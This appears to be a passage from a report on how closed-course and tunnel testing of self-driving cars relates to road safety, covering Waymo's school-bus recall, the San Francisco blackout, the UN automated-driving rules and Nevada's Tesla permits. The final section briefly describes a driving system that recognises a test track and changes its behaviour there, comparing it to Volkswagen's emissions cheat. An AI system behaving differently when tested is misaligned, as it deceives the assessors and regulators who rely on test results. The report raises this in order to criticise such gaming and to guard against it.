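Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a formal recall. It linked 12 citations to the fault and said that none of the cases had led to a collision. The fault therefore does not appear in Waymo's injury statistics. But The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that one of the cases Austin's school district documented involved a student who was crossing the street at the time.

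Austin's school district told NHTSA that five more violations occurred in November, after Waymo said its software update had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo told the district about it on 5 November, the day the rollout began. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused.

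### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December 2025, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for further tests. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, described the session in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. For four hours, district staff did whatever Waymo's people asked. He said that Waymo's cars later committed two or three more violations.

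Waymo described the same session as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in a statement included in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The company said it was reviewing what it had learned and that its cars had improved materially since the November update. The Texas Tribune likewise says the apparent aim was to help the cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals.

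In this case, outsiders can compare a session on a closed site with what the same company's cars later did on the road, which is rarely possible. The details leave some doubt about whether the session failed.

If Waymo was collecting data in the parking lot, it would have needed time to train and check new software before using it on the road, so a violation a few weeks later might involve software trained without that data. If Waymo was also testing the November update, as Hafezizadeh believed, the later violations are more damaging, because the update must either have passed in the lot and failed on the street, or failed in the lot and stayed in use. Waymo hasn't published the parking-lot results.

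The session also seems to have addressed a different problem from the one in the recall. Better data on lights and stop arms can help a car recognise a bus that is loading children, but the recall concerned a car that had stopped for the bus and then decided that it was itself in the way. Two cars among parked buses might never make that decision unless someone staged the traffic that led to it.

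A violation on 12 January 2026 had yet another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, says that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Data from the parking lot might have prevented this indirectly, by making the software confident enough not to send the question, but it would not have corrected the assistant's mistake.

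Five human drivers passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's point that people are bad at this too. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymo received 25 tickets between August 2025 and early March 2026. We can't tell from these numbers who is worse, because nobody has published how many stopped buses each group met. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports Waymo's own estimate that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week and do better than human drivers.

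Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, Audacy reports. Waymo says it has received no citations since that month. This is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holiday, when few school buses run. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Austin's tickets alone can't account for that majority, so NHTSA presumably has reports from elsewhere.

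### When San Francisco lost power

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers. Traffic lights went out across the city. Fortune (2025) reports that some of Waymo's taxis stopped before the dark intersections, while others stopped in the middle and other drivers had to swerve round them. Waymo paused the service that day.

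The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo said that its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. In its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of failed signals.

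A car can handle a dark traffic light on a proving ground and still cause delays in a city-wide power cut. Testers could switch off one light and watch one car cross correctly, perhaps after a short wait for confirmation. In a city-wide power cut, hundreds of cars meet dark lights at the same time. Suppose 500 cars each reach a dark light every two minutes and one in 20 asks for help. Remote staff would receive about 12 requests a minute, while on a normal day they might get very few of this kind. Each waiting car also blocks traffic and makes the next intersection harder. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut it covered also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to contact remote staff.

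This failure affected the whole fleet, so a test of one car wouldn't reveal it. It is also an example of the correlated failures that make the 3/n bound too low, because the cars all met the same unusual condition on the same day. An operator could test part of the problem with the fleet in a tunnel loop by cutting the cars' contact with remote staff while many of them were running, but that test couldn't reproduce thousands of dark traffic signals or human drivers trying to get past.

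Like the school-bus violations, a blocked intersection doesn't appear in injury statistics. An incident in Austin on 1 March 2026, when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, doesn't appear in them either. A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and local officials said the delay hadn't significantly affected their response. Austin has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including collisions, near misses and blocked traffic. An evaluator needs records like these alongside crash rates, because a car that is very good at avoiding collisions can still obstruct emergency vehicles.

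### Faults that controlled tests did catch

Controlled tests also find faults that would cause trouble on streets. The best-documented example here is Autoware, the free driving program that Liu and colleagues tested in simulation and at Mcity. It got stuck at a small roundabout in simulated traffic, and its developers fixed the fault without having to discover it on a real road. We have no road records from before and after the repair, so we can't tell how much it would have helped in real traffic.

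Waymo also tested its school-bus update before sending it to the fleet, and says the validation was successful. It doesn't describe the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests left out the situations that led to the later violations.

Public cases probably make controlled testing look less useful than it is. A company can fix a fault it finds on its own track without telling anyone, whereas a fault that reaches the street may lead to citations, videos and a recall. Counting the faults that got through doesn't show what share the tests caught, and only the companies have the records to work that out.

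## How regulators and test engineers weigh closed-course evidence

Engineers within companies, and regulators on behalf of the public, have to decide whether the evidence is good enough before a car moves from a track to a street or a fleet grows from ten cars to thousands. Neither group has a formula for converting closed-course miles into road miles.

### How engineers choose where to test

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems. The interviewees worked for nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, and had 2 to 12 years' experience. The researchers already had contact with seven of them, and relied on their accounts without inspecting any tests. The study is therefore better evidence of how engineers reason than of how common each practice is.

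The interviewees choose a test setting according to what they need to find out, rather than following a fixed sequence. Simulation may be enough to check a decision, such as when to change lanes, but it can't reveal a hardware fault or a delay in the car's electronics. Eight of the nine interviewees described looking for those problems by connecting more and more of the real car to a simulation, from the software alone up to the whole vehicle. A proving ground adds real sensors under controlled conditions, and public roads add situations that the simulation left out. Engineers also go back to earlier settings as the software changes.

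Two interviewees wanted to move suitable tests into simulation because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Preparing a car can also take a lot of work, since engineers may have to install cameras, positioning equipment and devices that read the car's internal signals.

The interviewees judged a simulator's realism by what it was used to test. A simulator that is good enough for testing braking decisions may be useless for testing cameras, because shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce.

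Test results can also fail to transfer between two versions of the same software. One engineer said that a neural network may behave differently after developers shrink it to run on a car's computer. Another described occasional serious failures that don't recur under identical conditions, and nobody had a general solution. A tunnel fleet might help with these failures, because it repeats the same route often enough to record one several times.

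For *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017), Knauss, Schröder and colleagues spoke to 26 people from five countries in 2015 and 2016. At the time, carmakers used proving grounds to approve safety features for release, but as little as possible because of the cost. They based their test scenarios on the most common patterns in accident data. Testers couldn't yet stage complex scenarios with several moving objects. Companies drove on public roads mainly to collect data for simulations.

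The interviewees in 2026 still complained about cost, but they counted road drives as evidence in their own right. Testers have also found ways around the limit on moving objects, such as the virtual traffic at Mcity. The studies may differ partly because the earlier one drew on specialists in crash-avoidance features that assist a human driver.

### When engineers decide they have enough

One of Song and colleagues' interviewees sets requirements before a round of tests and compares the results with them. Two others rely partly on experience when the boundary is unclear. Two said that time and money also affect how much they test. One described releasing software in phases with a mileage target for each phase, but another said it was hard to know how much road driving is enough. An interviewee in Japan treats official test scenarios as a minimum and human crash statistics as a higher standard.

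Song and colleagues combine these practices into a process with "evidence gates", which are checks that software must pass before it moves on. Developers check whether the scenarios are realistic and cover the intended conditions, whether the simulator suits the claim, and whether the data are complete. They also check whether the version they tested behaves like the one they will install in cars.

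After a gate, the developer can release the system, restrict its operational design domain, collect more evidence or redesign it. Restricting the domain is useful for a tunnel operator. Software that fails a gate for city streets because it has never encountered a cyclist could still pass one for a tunnel service.

The gates have no set pass marks, and nobody has yet tested the whole process in an industrial project. The interviewees did not agree on the hardest question, how safe is safe enough. But one of them expects the industry to rely less on "proven-in-use" arguments, which treat a system's past operation as evidence that it is safe. The claim that a car is "proven safe in our tunnels" is one such argument.

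### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules don't cover assisted driving, so they wouldn't apply to the supervised software that Boring first tried in the Loop.

The forum adopted the same requirements under two agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under a 1958 agreement, manufacturers can sell a car from one member country in the others without further checks. The US, Canada and China don't belong to it and voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. A vote under that agreement commits a country to consider adding the rules to its own law, so the adoption did not by itself change what Tesla has to do in Las Vegas.

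An official of the UN working party told AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says they will take effect about a month after adoption. January seems more likely for rules under the 1958 agreement, because its members have six months to object to a new regulation.

The rules combine an audit of the developer, three kinds of tests, and monitoring after release. Each can reveal problems that the others miss.

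| Part | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | How the company finds and manages dangers over the system's whole life | Whether a particular car drives well |
| Simulation | Many versions of a situation, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Track tests | How the real car responds to staged scenarios | Situations that nobody staged |
| Road tests | How the car copes with ordinary traffic | Dangers too rare to arise during the test |
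| Monitoring | What happens after release | Faults that have not yet caused a recorded event |

Track tests are therefore a required part of the evidence, but a manufacturer can't rely on them alone. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft rules didn't set a single performance measure. The manufacturer has to argue that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and WAM reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

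A tunnel loop doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table, but its records would be most useful for monitoring the tunnel service itself.

Closed-course data also helped to shape the rules. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that China contributed data from closed tracks, public roads and trials in which cars communicate with roadside equipment. China has also drafted a mandatory national standard that includes standardised test scenarios. The draft was awaiting approval in June.

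The EU has used a similar combination since 2022 in its type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Under type approval, an authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority assesses the manufacturer's safety management and the results of physical and virtual tests, and the manufacturer must report on the cars once they are in use.

The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its advocacy director calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.

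### Ten Teslas, then 5,000

Nevada gave Tesla two very different fleet limits within a month, and neither seems to have depended on closed-course evidence.

In June 2026, Tesla asked for a permit to run up to 5,000 driverless taxis in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, during the first 12 months. The request included two airports, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026). On 27 July, the authority issued an interim order allowing ten cars. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) describes the order's conditions. The cars had to stay in an approved area along the Strip and could not carry passengers on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. They also could not pick anyone up within a quarter mile of Harry Reid International Airport without further permission.

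The order required "appropriate human supervision", but the supervisor may not have had to be inside the car, since Tesla also had to tell passengers that it was driverless. Tesla had five working days to report a crash, a system failure or a car that became disabled on the road.

On 20 August the authority approved the full 5,000 cars, replacing the ten-car limit that Fortune and The Next Web had reported a day earlier. The airport remained off limits without the county aviation department's consent.

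The only official reason for the limit of ten is procedural. *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, ten was an interim number until a hearing could consider the full request. Gioino infers that the authority was following the pattern it had used for Zoox, which began with a limit of 65 cars. The August decision fits that pattern badly, because Tesla then received 50 times Zoox's current allowance of 100.

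Results from the first ten cars can't explain the increase either. The day before the hearing, Tesla's rides still had no announced start date.

Dnistran's *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis* reports that a Tesla engineer at the hearing called 5,000 "a ceiling" and said the company probably couldn't deploy that many within a year. Tesla would be satisfied with 2,500. Electrek's *Nevada caps Tesla’s Vegas ‘Robotaxi’ fleet at 10* estimated that the company had only about 20 unsupervised cars running at a time nationwide, so the permit probably did not limit the fleet.

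The hearing also covered emergencies. Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service* reports that Tesla was making a five-minute video to show first responders how to deal with its cars. The published conditions include inspections, insurance, crash reports and a 24-hour emergency contact, but no minimum test mileage or track result.

Neither the announcement nor the coverage of the hearing mentions the Las Vegas tunnels. Tesla asked the authority to keep parts of its application confidential, so it may have submitted tunnel data, but no public evidence shows that the commissioners considered any. The known tests in the Loop had a safety driver in every car, so they would have been weak support for a driverless service on the Strip.

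Nevada also relies on companies to certify their own cars. Tesla completed the state's self-certification process in November 2025, according to *Tesla obtains permit to operate its Robotaxi Service in Nevada*, a post by EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories. An EU authority would examine the evidence for a model before its sale. Nevada relies more on conditions and reports once the cars are running, so it matters a great deal whether someone acts on those reports.

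### How a safety case limits a claim

A safety case connects each claim about a system to the evidence for it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers how to build and assess one. The developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, and an independent assessor checks the reasoning. The standard doesn't set a number of miles or a list of tests to pass.

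Two international standards help make the claims specific. ISO 34503 gives a common way to describe an operational design domain, including the road and its surroundings, conditions such as rain and light, and other traffic. ISO 34502 sets out how to choose scenarios and use them to test a system in its domain. It groups dangers by whether they affect what the car detects, how other traffic moves, or how well the car controls its own motion.

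For a tunnel service, the domain might be two named one-way tunnels with artificial light, a dry surface and a maximum speed of 35 mph. Testers could then check how the car responds to a coloured lamp that hides a stopped car, a car ahead that brakes suddenly, and a patch of water that reduces grip. If the operator adds city junctions to the domain, the safety case needs new claims about crossing traffic and separate evidence to support them.

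Trespassers got into the Loop about twice a month before the self-driving tests, so a safety case would have to cover what the car does when it meets one, even if the operating domain excludes them. The operator could support this part of the case with staged tests using dummies and with records of how well the gates work.

One of Song and colleagues' interviewees uses goal structuring notation, a diagram that divides a large claim into smaller ones until specific evidence can support each one. This makes gaps easier to see, but the diagram can't determine how much risk is acceptable, which the interviewee said may involve ethical and legal judgement as well as engineering. Two other interviewees said that such arguments are harder to make for machine-learned software because developers can't easily explain its behaviour.

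### Widening the domain in steps

Companies in Las Vegas have mostly expanded gradually. Zoox began in 2025 with free rides, and in July 2026 the state allowed it to charge fares and run up to 100 cars. By then it had driven more than 3 million miles in the city, according to Gioino. Waymo received permission in July to drive without anyone in the car, and a month later to charge passengers.

Motional took longer. It began carrying Uber passengers with human supervision in 2022 and started driverless rides in December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). The driverless service began with about 24 cars on the Strip and in nearby shopping districts, and excluded highways, according to BOL News' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches its first driverless Uber robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. By then Motional had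 driven more than a million miles in the city, but it had also paused its rollout to redesign its technology around large AI models, so some of those miles may have been driven with software it no longer uses.

Starting with a small fleet limits the harm if the developer is wrong about the cars' safety. Suppose human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles and the new cars have ten times that rate. If each car drives 100 miles a day, ten cars will cover 90,000 miles in three months and have about 3 injury crashes. A fleet of 5,000 would have about 1,350.

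But a small step provides little evidence about injuries. A ten-car fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 76% chance of finishing the three months without an injury crash, and the dangerous fleet would have about a 7% chance. Whoever approves the next step also needs evidence from more frequent events, such as interventions, near misses and traffic violations. The authority's requirement to report system failures and disabled cars was useful for this reason.

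Regulators can also shrink a domain again. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars entered active construction zones. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports that Waymo then paused freeway trips in all its US markets and filed two recalls. Such a reversal is easier if the safety case treats freeways as a separate part of the domain with their own evidence.

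### Rewriting the tunnel claim

Suppose a tunnel operator says its software is "proven safe in our tunnels, so ready for the city". With the right records, the operator could instead make a claim that an assessor can check. The numbers in this example are invented.

> From March to August, software version 4.2 drove 100,000 miles in two one-way tunnels and 20,000 miles in their stations, at up to 35 mph, with a safety driver in every car. It had no collisions, but the drivers intervened 240 times, and replays suggest that six of those interventions, all in stations, prevented a collision. The cars met no cyclists, crossing traffic, oncoming traffic, rain or snow. These results support further supervised driving with version 4.2 on the same routes, but they do not show that it is ready to drive there without supervision, or to drive on city streets at all. Before supervised tests on one surface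 route, the operator will correct the station fault, repeat the tunnel tests with the new version, and run staged tests with pedestrians, cyclists and crossing cars.

The original slogan hid a serious problem in the stations. Without the drivers, the software would have had about one collision every 3,300 station miles, or about 300 per million. Because this estimate is based on only six such collisions, the true rate could be as high as about 590 per million miles at the 95% confidence level.

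The tunnel sections look better, but the record is too short to call them "proven safe". With no collisions and no interventions that prevented one, the 3/n formula gives an upper limit of 30 collisions per million miles, about nine times the average rate at which American vehicles are involved in police-reported crashes. This limit assumes that the miles were independent and that the operator judged every intervention correctly.

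The new claim also makes it possible to plan later steps. The operator should set the required distances and pass marks in advance, so that it can't choose them to suit the results.

| Next step | Evidence to collect first | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| A few cars without drivers, only in the tunnels | Enough supervised miles with the corrected version; staged tests with a stalled car and an intruder | A collision, or a failure to stop for a person |
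| Safety drivers on one street route, by day and in dry weather | Staged tests of crossings and cyclists; simulation of the route | More dangerous errors than the plan allows |
| No drivers on that route | Supervised miles there, with a review of each intervention | A serious traffic violation, or a blocked emergency vehicle |
| Night, rain or more streets | Tests of each added condition | A worse record in the new condition |

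The operator could take the first two steps in either order, because supervised street tests don't require the tunnel cars to be driverless. Evidence from the street would help more with the later steps.

### Delay and gaming

A developer might object that demands like these keep safer cars off the road. If the car really is safer, a delay can lead to many more injuries. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for comparable human drivers. If a regulator delayed an equally safe fleet by three months, and the fleet would have replaced 10 million miles of human driving a month, there would be about 93 more injury crashes.

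This argument is strong for a company with a long record on streets, and a regulator would need a good reason to make such a company repeat routine track tests. It is much weaker for an operator with only tunnel miles, because nobody yet knows whether its cars would prevent injuries or cause them. Stepwise approval also reduces the delay, since the operator doesn't need hundreds of millions of miles before its first supervised street trip. Shared rules may reduce it further, because a manufacturer under the 1958 agreement won't have to satisfy each country separately.

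Another objection is that developers can game track tests. Volkswagen did this with emissions tests, using software that recognised when a diesel car was being tested and reduced its emissions only then. A driving system could likewise change its behaviour if it recognised a proving ground, but a developer could also mislead an assessor without such software. Two of Song and colleagues' interviewees said that after a failed certification test, it is important to find and correct the fault quickly before another attempt. If the next attempt uses the same scenario, the system may pass with a correction that works in few others.

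Besides varying the scenarios, assessors can compare track results with road records. The UN rules also require cars to store safety data and manufacturers to report on performance after release. This information should expose a car that passes on the track but drives badly on public roads, though only after it is in use there.

Tunnel operators can improve their figures without cheating on a test. They can run the software at quiet times, which outsiders could detect if operators published their mileage by hour. They can also ask safety drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would show up only in records of how close each car came to hitting something.
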